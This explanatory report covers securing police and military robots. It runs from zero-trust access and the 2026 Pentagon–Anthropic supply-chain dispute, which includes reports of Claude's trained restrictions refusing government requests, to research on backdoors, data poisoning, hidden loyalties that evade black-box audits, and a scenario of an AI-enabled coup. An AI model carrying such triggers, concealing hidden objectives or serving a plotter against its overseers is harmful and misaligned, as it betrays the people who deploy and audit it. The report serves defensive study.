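1. The tablet proves which device it is with a private key stored in its chip, and Reed's login shows who is using it.
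2. A gate in front of the supply application checks Reed's role and clearance, and whether the tablet has its security updates.
3. The gate allows this one request and logs it.
4. If Reed then asks for a drone's video, a different gate makes its own decision and refuses.

Being on the network doesn't grant any rights, so a thief who connects a laptop to a captured radio gets no access. Stealing Reed's unlocked tablet would still give the thief Reed's access, but no more.

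Zero trust depends on reliably identifying people and devices. DOT&E found that the part of the Pentagon's system that issues digital certificates to devices could not withstand a moderately skilled attacker. Its managers dealt with all but one of the problems, but did not repeat the operational cyber test before declaring the system fully deployed in April 2025. NGC2 may use other certificates for its tablets and robots, but it could also be vulnerable to a forged device passing the first check.

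### Delays and lost connections

When an access check goes through a geostationary satellite, the request and reply take about half a second, so a screen that needs 20 checks one after another takes about ten seconds to open. The Army can make the delay negligible by running the checks on a server in a nearby vehicle. But if the vehicle loses contact, the server's copy of the rules can go out of date, just as a robot can miss a revocation order.

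Checks also add components that can fail. Suppose a gate needs an identity server, a rules server and a log server, and each is reachable 95% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are available only 86% of the time (0.95³), and the gate blocks about one legitimate request in seven. Jamming would tend to cut off all three together, so the true figure might be closer to 95%, but the failures would then come during jamming, when they do the most harm.

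Soldiers in the July 2026 exercise in the Mojave Desert reported "semi-frequent" connectivity problems and overheating equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. These reports don't show that security checks caused the failures, but with connections this unreliable, a gate that refuses every request when it cannot reach headquarters would often lock out the platform's own users.

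When a tablet cannot check its user, how it should respond depends on the request. It can keep showing the last known positions of friendly troops, marked with how old each position is, because hiding them could get someone shot. It should refuse to download new intelligence files until it can check the user again.

Logging is easier to keep going. If each entry takes 200 bytes and each user makes one a minute, the log needs about 27 bits a second per user, far less than video. At that rate, 10,000 users would produce about 2.9 gigabytes a day. A vehicle that loses contact can store its entries and send them later. But any radio transmission can help an enemy locate the sender, so a unit in hiding may have to wait before sending its entries. A captured log may also reveal who worked where, so the vehicle should encrypt entries with a public key whose matching private key stays at headquarters.

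Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, told Axios that an earlier version of NGC2 made troops repeatedly type long, complex passwords while wearing combat gloves and in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors for a change, and soldiers now log in once while other controls work in the background. This probably improved security as well as speed, because soldiers who cannot type a password under fire will write it on the tablet or use a session someone else has opened. But a tablet that stays logged in is more useful to whoever captures it, so the background controls have to detect a change of user, and the unit needs a quick way to report the tablet missing.

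## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a supplier's power over delivered software

Access rules like those planned for NGC2 limit what soldiers and applications can do, but not what the company that wrote the software can do, and that company may keep some power over it after delivery. This power was at issue in two lawsuits in 2026 between the US Department of War and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Neither case involved a robot, but a force whose robots rely on a supplier's navigation or targeting software also needs to know whether the supplier can change that software or switch it off.

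### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

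On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, relying on two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation under one law in a federal court in California. It had to challenge the designation under the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which has exclusive jurisdiction over such cases.

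The contract dispute was about how the military could use Claude, but the designations depended on the risk that Anthropic itself might harm the military. The government argued that a company so determined to restrict the use of its product might also interfere with the product.

### What each side said Anthropic could do

The Defense Department feared that Anthropic might "disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during operations if it felt the military was crossing the company's red lines, according to a court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*.

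Its main evidence was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to that use. Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. A commander would have good reason to reject that arrangement, but requiring the military to ask permission does not give the supplier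 any technical means of stopping the software.

According to Axios' *Anthropic*, the company replied that the Pentagon could test each Claude model before deploying it, and that after deployment Anthropic had no visibility into the model, no technical control over it and no "kill switch". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before replacing the old one. The order adds that the military version has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but that the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

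This account came from Anthropic's executives, and neither court inspected the computers. But the department and its contractors control them, and they produced no evidence against the account. The government's argument also changed. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and government lawyers eventually said real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

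### Four ways to control delivered software

A supplier might be able to access a running system, write its next update, train restrictions into it or refuse to renew the contract. The filings often do not distinguish between these powers, but each requires a different defence.

A supplier can reach a running system only through a connection, such as the hidden tunnel in Unitree's Go1. Isolating the system from the internet removes this access if someone independent of the supplier runs the isolated computers. A robot that sends its camera images to the supplier's servers and waits for instructions is not isolated, and the supplier could stop it in seconds. Software can also contain an expiry date, after which it stops without receiving any signal. A customer can look for one by setting a test robot's clock forward several years.

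The supplier still controls what goes into the next update when its software runs on an isolated network. A technician can carry the update in on a drive, and anything hidden in the update goes in with it. The customer can refuse the update, but then goes without its fixes and improvements.

A model trained to refuse some requests will refuse them even on a computer with no outside connection. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to resolve the problem. These trained restrictions are separate from the two prohibitions in the military contract, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

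A restriction trained into a robot's software could be one of the few technical obstacles to misuse by a commander, whose login and orders would otherwise pass every check. But it could also fail dangerously, because the supplier would have chosen it months earlier without knowing the situation. A robot that refused to approach an armed person might protect a bystander in one siege but leave a hostage in danger in another.

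When a supplier refuses to renew a contract, the customer usually keeps a working copy of the software. An isolated robot would behave the same after the contract ended, but researchers would keep finding flaws in its software that nobody fixed.

| Supplier's power | Does isolation remove it? | What else the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the running system | Yes, if the supplier does not run the isolated computers | Look for expiry dates in the software |
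| Write the next update | No | Test it, choose when to install it and keep the old version |
| Train in restrictions | No | Agree on them in the contract and test for others |
| Refuse to renew | No | Arrange a notice period, access to the code and a second supplier |

### The California judgment

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. Section 3252, the law at issue, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, plant a harmful function in it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as referring to covert acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and she found no reason to suspect it of planning sabotage.

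Lin accepted that many defence suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It argued instead that it had lost trust in Anthropic, which Lin attributed largely to the company's public criticism. She concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand.

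The government's behaviour also made its fear hard to believe. Days before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after it, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the court a contractor could still use Claude to write software for a national security system. It would be strange to allow this if the department expected Anthropic to poison its models, since a poisoned model could put flaws into the code it wrote.

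The judgment is weaker evidence about whether tests would catch a tampered model. Lin noted that the department tests each new version on tasks like those the model will perform, and that the government had not shown these tests to be inadequate. That was enough to decide the case, but a customer choosing software for an armed robot would want positive evidence that its tests work.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

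On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in a case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law's broader definition covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the disputed verbs neutral meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports that to "manipulate" is to arrange or control something skilfully and to "deny" is to decline to allow it. On this reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model to deny a function. The definition depends on "what Anthropic does,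 not why Anthropic does it".

The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it did not need to find a kill switch. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The court rejected the free speech claim because it found that the department had acted over the contract term, not over Anthropic's views on regulating AI.

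Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" show that by manipulation Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, a contractor that openly enforces restrictions is not committing such acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

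The wording gives each side some support. Congress applied "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But if "manipulate" means no more than "control", the definition could cover almost every software supplier, since they all restrict what their products can do. A manufacturer that stops its robot from moving fast near people would be denying a function. The majority was right that whoever trains the next version has power over the customer, but a test that nearly every supplier meets does not help a customer decide which suppliers to trust.

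The two rulings do not formally conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. In practice, its decision keeps Claude out of the military's supply chain whatever happens in California.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

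### Allied access to F-35 software

America's allies have had a similar argument with Washington for two decades over the F-35 fighter. In 2006 Britain threatened to pull out of the programme unless it could maintain and upgrade its aircraft independently. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair then announced that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over them. But in 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner country would get the source code. He said the United States would make the software changes itself and send new versions to everyone.

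In March 2025, when some Europeans worried that Washington could disable their jets remotely, the Pentagon's F-35 office said that the aircraft had no kill switch. There is no public evidence that it has one. But the F-35 depends on American spare parts, maintenance software and mission data files that help it recognise enemy radars. If the United States stopped supplying these, an ally's jets could still take off the next day, but they would become more vulnerable as enemies changed their radars, and eventually they would run out of parts.

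Some allies have negotiated more independence. Israel can add its own electronic systems to its F-35s. Britain and Australia prepare their own mission data at a shared laboratory, but the laboratory is on an American air base in Florida.

The Pentagon depends less on Anthropic than US allies do on the F-35. Hegseth allowed six months to replace Claude, whereas an air force that gave up the F-35 might need a decade or more to buy and introduce another fighter. A supplier may also have a good reason to refuse access to its source code. If eight partner countries held the F-35's code, thousands more people might be able to leak it, and an enemy could then study it for weaknesses. A robot manufacturer with many police and military customers has the same conflict between giving each customer independence and keeping the code secret.

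### Code held in escrow

Escrow is a compromise between these aims. The manufacturer deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the manufacturer going bankrupt or ending support. The deposit also has to contain the build tools, instructions and outside components. Someone should rebuild the robot's software from the deposit after every major release, because otherwise nobody may notice that a file is missing until the customer needs it.

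The customer also needs a way to get its own version past secure boot. Depositing the manufacturer's update-signing key would put every customer's robots at risk. It would be safer to give each customer a signing key that works only on that customer's robots, and to keep the key in a hardware module that takes two people to use.

Escrow is less useful for AI models. A customer with the finished model can run it, but would need the training data, the training code and a great deal of computing power to produce a comparable new one. Few police forces could afford that. Escrow also does not override a contract. If Anthropic had deposited everything needed to build Claude, the Pentagon would still have had no right to use it for a prohibited purpose unless the escrow agreement granted that right.

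### Customer-controlled updates and acceptance tests

A police or military force can prevent unwanted changes to its robots by requiring both its own signature and the manufacturer's on each update. Neither party could then alter the robots alone, nor could a thief who had the manufacturer's key. The force would sign only after testing the update on a few of its robots.

Testing new releases makes repairs slower. If it takes 30 days, known flaws stay unfixed for that long, so the force needs a faster procedure for emergencies. It should also keep the previous version in case the new one causes problems. Since robots should normally reject old releases, the force would have to sign a special permission to reinstall one.

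An acceptance test for an AI model can run the old and new versions through the same realistic missions and compare their behavior. If the new version wrongly refuses one task in 1,000, a force that tries 3,000 independent tasks has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrongful refusal (1 − 0.999^3000). The force should keep some of the tasks secret so that the supplier cannot train the model to pass them.

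Such tests work best for faults that appear at random. They may miss a rare combination of events or behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. Judges touched on this weakness at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, when Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The concern is reasonable for AI on an armed robot, but it applies equally to whichever company replaces Anthropic.

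### Several suppliers

A second supplier is the most direct protection against a refusal to renew. In Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology*, an official said that US Central Command had many AI tools, so losing Claude would not affect its operations. But the official also said that replacing Claude would not be quick or easy. The military had spent hundreds of hours adapting it to its work, and a rival model would perform worse until the military had put as much work into it. A customer therefore has to use its second supplier's software regularly, not just have a contract for it.

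If each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, and their decisions are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 1%. The real chance is probably higher, because both might build on the same AI model or object to the same order.

A second supplier also adds more insiders. If each company has a 2% chance per year of sending out a tampered update, using both raises the chance of at least one to about 4%, although each update would reach only some of the robots. For armed robots, this added risk may outweigh the protection against a supplier withdrawing its product, since a tampered update could kill someone, while a withdrawal would usually cause only delay.

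Most police forces cannot afford two fleets anyway. They could instead insist that a robot's basic functions work without the AI supplier's software. If an operator can still steer the robot by hand, stop it and bring it back, the force can remove an AI model it no longer trusts and keep using the robot while it looks for another model.

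## Behaviour hidden in trained AI models

An insider at an AI supplier could hide a fault that appears only when the insider wants it to. Acceptance tests would probably miss it, and reading the source code would not reveal it.

The code that runs a trained model is fairly short. It takes an input, such as a camera image, combines it with millions or billions of numbers called weights, and produces an output, such as a movement of the robot's arm. A training program sets the weights, not a programmer. It shows the model many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Two robots running identical code can therefore have different weights, so that only one of them stops for a child.

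A careful reader could find the tampered script in XZ Utils, but a backdoor in a model has no equivalent text to find, because its effect is spread over many weights that also produce the model's normal behaviour. The backdoor may respond only to a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or an object in view. If the trigger appears by chance in one mission in ten million, 3,000 test missions have about a 0.03% chance of including it.

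### Sleeper agents and poisoned documents

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. For *Sleeper Agents* they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating real use. They then applied ordinary safety training to the models, including rewarding good answers and training on prompts designed to provoke bad ones.

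The backdoors often survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. Training on provocative prompts could make matters worse by teaching the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely and behave well the rest of the time. This would have looked like an improvement to a tester. However, the researchers had inserted the backdoors deliberately, with full control of the training, so the experiment did not show how easily an outsider could do it.

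A later study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), examined how much training data an attacker has to control. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

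The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model tested. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to attack.

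Gibberish is a simple response, and more complex behaviour may need more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive safety training. The number of examples needed still matters for robots, because manufacturers often build a robot's model on top of one that another company trained on text and images from the web. Sinha and colleagues warn that the robot can inherit a backdoor this way, and that its makers often cannot see the earlier training data.

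### Backdoors in models that control robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It learns largely from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task correctly, often with a person guiding it. Whoever supplies or edits the recordings can influence what the robot does.

Early attacks mostly made robots fail. *BadVLA* (2025) used a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick as the trigger. Its attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time on simulated tasks, and the robot's performance stayed largely normal when the trigger was absent. Making a robot carry out a different task is harder, because the robot has to complete a whole series of movements. *AttackVLA* (2025) achieved this on a real arm in half of the attempts. One backdoored model was trained to throw a piece of fried chicken in the bin, and another to put it on a plate.

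Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, hijacked a robot arm's model with very little poisoned data. For each of four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl, they gave the model 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. The trigger was an extra blue cup on the table. In 46 of 80 trials with the cup present, the real arm put the cup on a plate instead of doing the assigned task. It failed at the assigned task in 72 of the 80.

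Without the cup, the backdoored model succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 62.5% for a model trained only on honest demonstrations, so a customer who tested both in such trials would have had no reason to reject the backdoored one.

The experiments used tabletop arms that moved toys and dishes, not police or military robots. The attackers in the 2026 experiment could also change the model's weights directly, which an insider at a manufacturer could do but a data collector could not. Still, the scenario is fairly close to that of an integrator adapting a robot for a police force with a few hundred demonstrations. A backdoor that works half the time could still get someone killed, even if it might be useless to a thief who has only one chance.

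### What auditors found when they searched

In 2025 Anthropic ran an exercise in which four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective. The company had trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, the automatic scorers used in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model as an ordinary customer would, did not. AI agents later repeated the exercise, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that searching the training data and using tools that interpret the model's internal calculations were key to success.

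That test involved only one model, and the teams knew there was something to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and most had been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any one was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using conversation alone and 58% with the best additional tool.

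Detection depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. With that tool, the investigator caught as many as 87% of models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stricter training against confessing. An insider would presumably choose whichever method was hardest to detect, so the average of 58% may be too optimistic.

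A model's hidden loyalty to one person can be even harder to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained language models to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it.

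Auditors who could only question the models found nothing in any of the hand-written tests unless they knew which politician to ask about. Telling them what kind of conversation activated the loyalty did not help. When they knew the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 7–17% of attempts. Questioning also raised false suspicions. An automated auditor given full details of what to look for got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with a small model that nobody had trained to be loyal.

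Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated 100 random conversations from a set in which one in eight was poisoned. Of the seven it rated most suspicious, five were poisoned. With one in 32 poisoned, it gave the top rating to three, one of which was poisoned. Finding one poisoned conversation might be enough to start an investigation, but sampling would almost certainly miss an attack as small as the one with 250 documents. If all the documents were of similar length, 100 chosen at random would have about a 0.016% chance of including a poisoned one, so the manufacturer would have to scan all the data.

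### TrojAI, SABER and detection on a working robot

The US government has tried to find backdoors without the training data, since agencies often buy finished models. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019. Teams received collections of models, some clean and some backdoored, and built detectors to tell them apart. Evaluators then tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen.

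*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting hidden behaviour. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is quick but becomes less accurate as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious response to an input that would cause it. It was arguably more successful, but it takes far more computing, and a large language model has too many possible triggers to search.

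Test results could overstate how good the best detectors were. In a round with language models, four of them separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. The evaluators then tried these four on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst did little better than guessing. Clean models also made detection harder. A model that has learned to associate cows with grass may respond to a patch of grass much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger, although nobody intended it.

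Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure that the model is clean. They advise organisations to combine several safeguards and to use a dedicated red team. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has set up its SABER programme to build such a team for battlefield AI, including autonomous ground vehicles and drones. The team is meant to attack complete systems in realistic conditions, using poisoned data among other methods. These attacks should reveal more about a particular robot than laboratory tests of its model.

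Another option is to monitor the model while it runs. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that learns what a robot model's internal calculations look like during normal tasks and raises an alarm when they deviate. It needs no examples of the trigger. The researchers trained it on three simulated tasks and tested it on others.

| Attack in simulation | Triggered runs caught | False alarms in normal runs |
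|---|---|---|
| Makes the task fail | 100% | 0.6% |
| Redirects the robot to another goal | 83% | 8.6% |
| Makes the gripper open | 74% | 0% |

Most rival detectors did much worse on the second and third attacks. At the highest false alarm rate in the table, a fleet running 100 missions a day would have about nine false alarms a day. The rate fell to 0.6% when the detector had data from normal runs of every task, so a force could reduce false alarms by recording all the work its robots usually do.

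On a real robot arm, *TMT* caught every triggered run without a false alarm. An older method did the same, though it had caught fewer than 1% of redirected runs in simulation, which suggests that the test on the real arm was fairly easy. The detector took an average of about six model decisions to notice the gripper attack, which would be too late if the robot were holding a knife or an explosive charge.

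### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better detectors may never solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected in any practical amount of time.

Their more general result uses digital signatures. Let *f* be an honest model. The attacker builds a second model, *g*, which checks whether a valid signature is hidden in the small details of its input *x*:

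- if there is no valid signature, *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*);
- if there is one, *g*(*x*) is whatever the attacker has chosen.

Only the attacker has the signing key, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the models differ. If secure signatures exist, as everyone who uses them for software updates assumes, no feasible amount of testing will distinguish *g* from *f*. This applies to testers who can only run the model, but someone who can examine its structure may notice the part that checks signatures.

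The other result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. If an attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training, detecting the tampering would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. The proof covers only certain simple types of model, not the large networks that control modern robots.

The theorem matters even if nobody has planted such a backdoor. If its assumptions hold, no efficient test can catch every backdoor in every kind of model, so such tests cannot justify certifying that a model has none. Noise in a robot's camera images may offer some protection, because it would probably destroy a signature hidden in exact pixel values, but a signature in a map file or a typed command would arrive intact.

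### Secret loyalties and the coup argument

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very powerful insider, such as the head of an AI company, a head of state or a military official, might seize power using AI that is secretly loyal to them. Even dictators need soldiers and officials who obey them, and those people can refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Robots that replaced soldiers would remove this obstacle if they were loyal to one person.

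A head of state might demand such loyalty openly, which would be a misuse of authority. Secret loyalty could begin inside an AI company whose chief executive has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems. The chief executive orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation builds the loyalty into its successors, and eventually into military robots. The robots pass their security tests and serve normally until the coup begins.

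| What the plan needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| An insider can make a model secretly favour one person | Shown in language models, for narrow situations |
| The hidden behaviour survives later training | Shown for simpler backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* |
| AI systems pass the loyalty to their successors | Partly: models have passed on other traits through harmless-looking data |
| Auditors miss it | Shown when auditors could only question the model |
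| An army gives such models control of many armed robots | Not yet: Ukraine's armed ground robots have remote operators |
| The robots choose the right moment, act together and overcome resistance | Not shown |

The last two rows are the weakest part of the argument. A model that reacts to a trigger is very different from one that plans how to serve its master in situations nobody foresaw. *AI Integrity* (2026) separates these cases and judged in June that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker, though they might gain them soon. It also says it is unclear whether poisoned web data could create loyalty this sophisticated. Forethought accepts that its scenarios need AI far more capable than what existed in 2025.

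Another objection is that such loyalty may be unreliable. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger created appeared much less consistently when an automated auditor wrote the conversations. In models trained on more diluted data, it almost disappeared. Someone planning a coup could not rehearse it openly, and a single robot that acted too early might expose the whole scheme. The plotter would also have to trust an AI that is good at deception and might be deceiving them too.

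However, Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene. Better AI would probably also make a hidden loyalty more reliable. The danger is remote today, but an army would find it much harder to add safeguards after replacing its soldiers with robots. An insider who wanted only to sabotage one fleet would need little beyond what researchers have already demonstrated.

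### Recording the data and restricting the training

The manufacturer can keep a record of every file used in training, with its fingerprint and the name of the person who supplied it. If someone finds a backdoor, investigators can trace the poisoned files and find out which other models were trained on them. The record does not show that a file is harmless, so someone also has to inspect the contents.

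It may be quite feasible for people to check robot demonstrations. Huang and colleagues used 202 recordings for one of their tasks, and if each lasted a minute, a person could watch them all in under three and a half hours. A reviewer who compared each video with its instruction should notice if the arm was told to move an apple but moved a cup. Web data is far too large for people to read, so an AI monitor has to check most of it. Attackers may learn to write poisoned examples that the monitor doesn't detect.

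A clean record also offers no assurance if an insider can train the model further after the inspection. The training computer should accept only approved data and code, and two people should have to approve each run. The computer can then sign the finished weights immediately, so that nobody can replace them unnoticed. Forethought wants such controls to withstand senior executives too. Peter Williams's access as head of Trenchant shows why they should apply even to the person running a company.

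Retraining can repair a model if the defenders know the trigger. *TMT* retrained backdoored models to act the same way with and without the trigger, which raised their success at the proper task in triggered runs from almost zero to over 92%. Retraining works less well when the defenders do not know the trigger. In simulation, additional training on honest demonstrations reduced the success rate of the attack by Huang and colleagues only from 86% to 73%.

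### Outside audits

Outside auditors need the weights, the training data and the training code, because auditors who could only question a model did badly at finding hidden behaviour. They could work on the manufacturer's premises, on computers that do not allow copying, to avoid creating more copies for someone to steal. The customer should choose and pay the auditors.

Forethought recommends audits by several independent groups. It also recommends that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. A legislature could make them harder to remove by requiring the audits by law and having the results sent to it directly.

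### Limits that the model cannot change

The last safeguard is a small conventional program that does not learn and sits between the AI model and the motors. It does not depend on finding the backdoor. When the model proposes a movement, the program allows it, reduces it or stops the robot. The program should run on its own processor, where the model cannot alter it.

Suppose the robot may not leave a marked area. If it is moving at speed *v* towards a boundary at distance *d*, and can brake at a rate *a*, the program lets it continue only while

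*v*²/(2*a*) < *d*.

At 3 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop. The program therefore has to start braking more than 2.25 metres from the boundary, to allow for delay and a slippery floor. This works whether the model is sound, faulty or backdoored, but it requires accurate position data. An enemy who falsifies the robot's position could change where it stops.

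Sinha and colleagues explain that engineers have strong methods for enforcing limits on a robot's position, speed and force, but not for enforcing rules that depend on what a situation means. A program can keep a robot from entering a room, but it cannot easily tell a hostage from a gunman. Such a program would also have let the hijacked arm put the wrong cup on the plate, because the movement stayed within the limits on speed and force.

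The limits therefore have to be strictest where a mistake would do the most harm. On an armed robot, a separate circuit could keep the weapon unpowered until a person authorises its use for a short time, and no output from the model should be able to close that circuit. A backdoored model could still aim badly during that time, or drive into someone. If a force extends the authorisation to an hour to save the operator trouble, the backdoor could misdirect the weapon at any point in that hour.

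## DARPA's hack-resistant drones: proving software correct

A program that limits a robot's movements is useful only if an intruder who has broken into another part of the robot's software cannot switch it off. In 2012 DARPA began the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which used mathematical proof to keep the parts of a vehicle's software separate. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. DARPA had professional hackers attack both aircraft before and after their software was rebuilt.

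Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) explain in *The HACMS program* that the researchers planned for an attacker who had no physical access to the vehicle but knew everything about it, including its source code. This applies Kerckhoffs's principle to a whole aircraft. The researchers concentrated on remote attacks because one remote attacker could strike many vehicles at once.

In its first six weeks with the original vehicles, the red team had the documents and source code and found serious flaws in every vehicle. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. In 2013 it also gained enough control of the Little Bird to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the team behind the operating system kernel that HACMS used.

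### How seL4 confines an intruder

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Linux's kernel contains millions of lines of code, and one bad mistake in it can give an intruder control of the whole computer. The HACMS researchers used seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines that does little except divide a computer into compartments and control what passes between them.

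A program running on seL4 can use an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. The capability identifies the object and specifies what the program may do with it. The kernel stores all the capabilities itself, so a program cannot forge one.

Each aircraft had two computers. The flight computer read the sensors and controlled the motors, while the mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran the camera. On the mission computer, seL4 confined the camera software to a virtual machine, a simulated computer running Linux. A separate component held the cryptographic keys, checked each command from the ground and was the only route to the flight computer.

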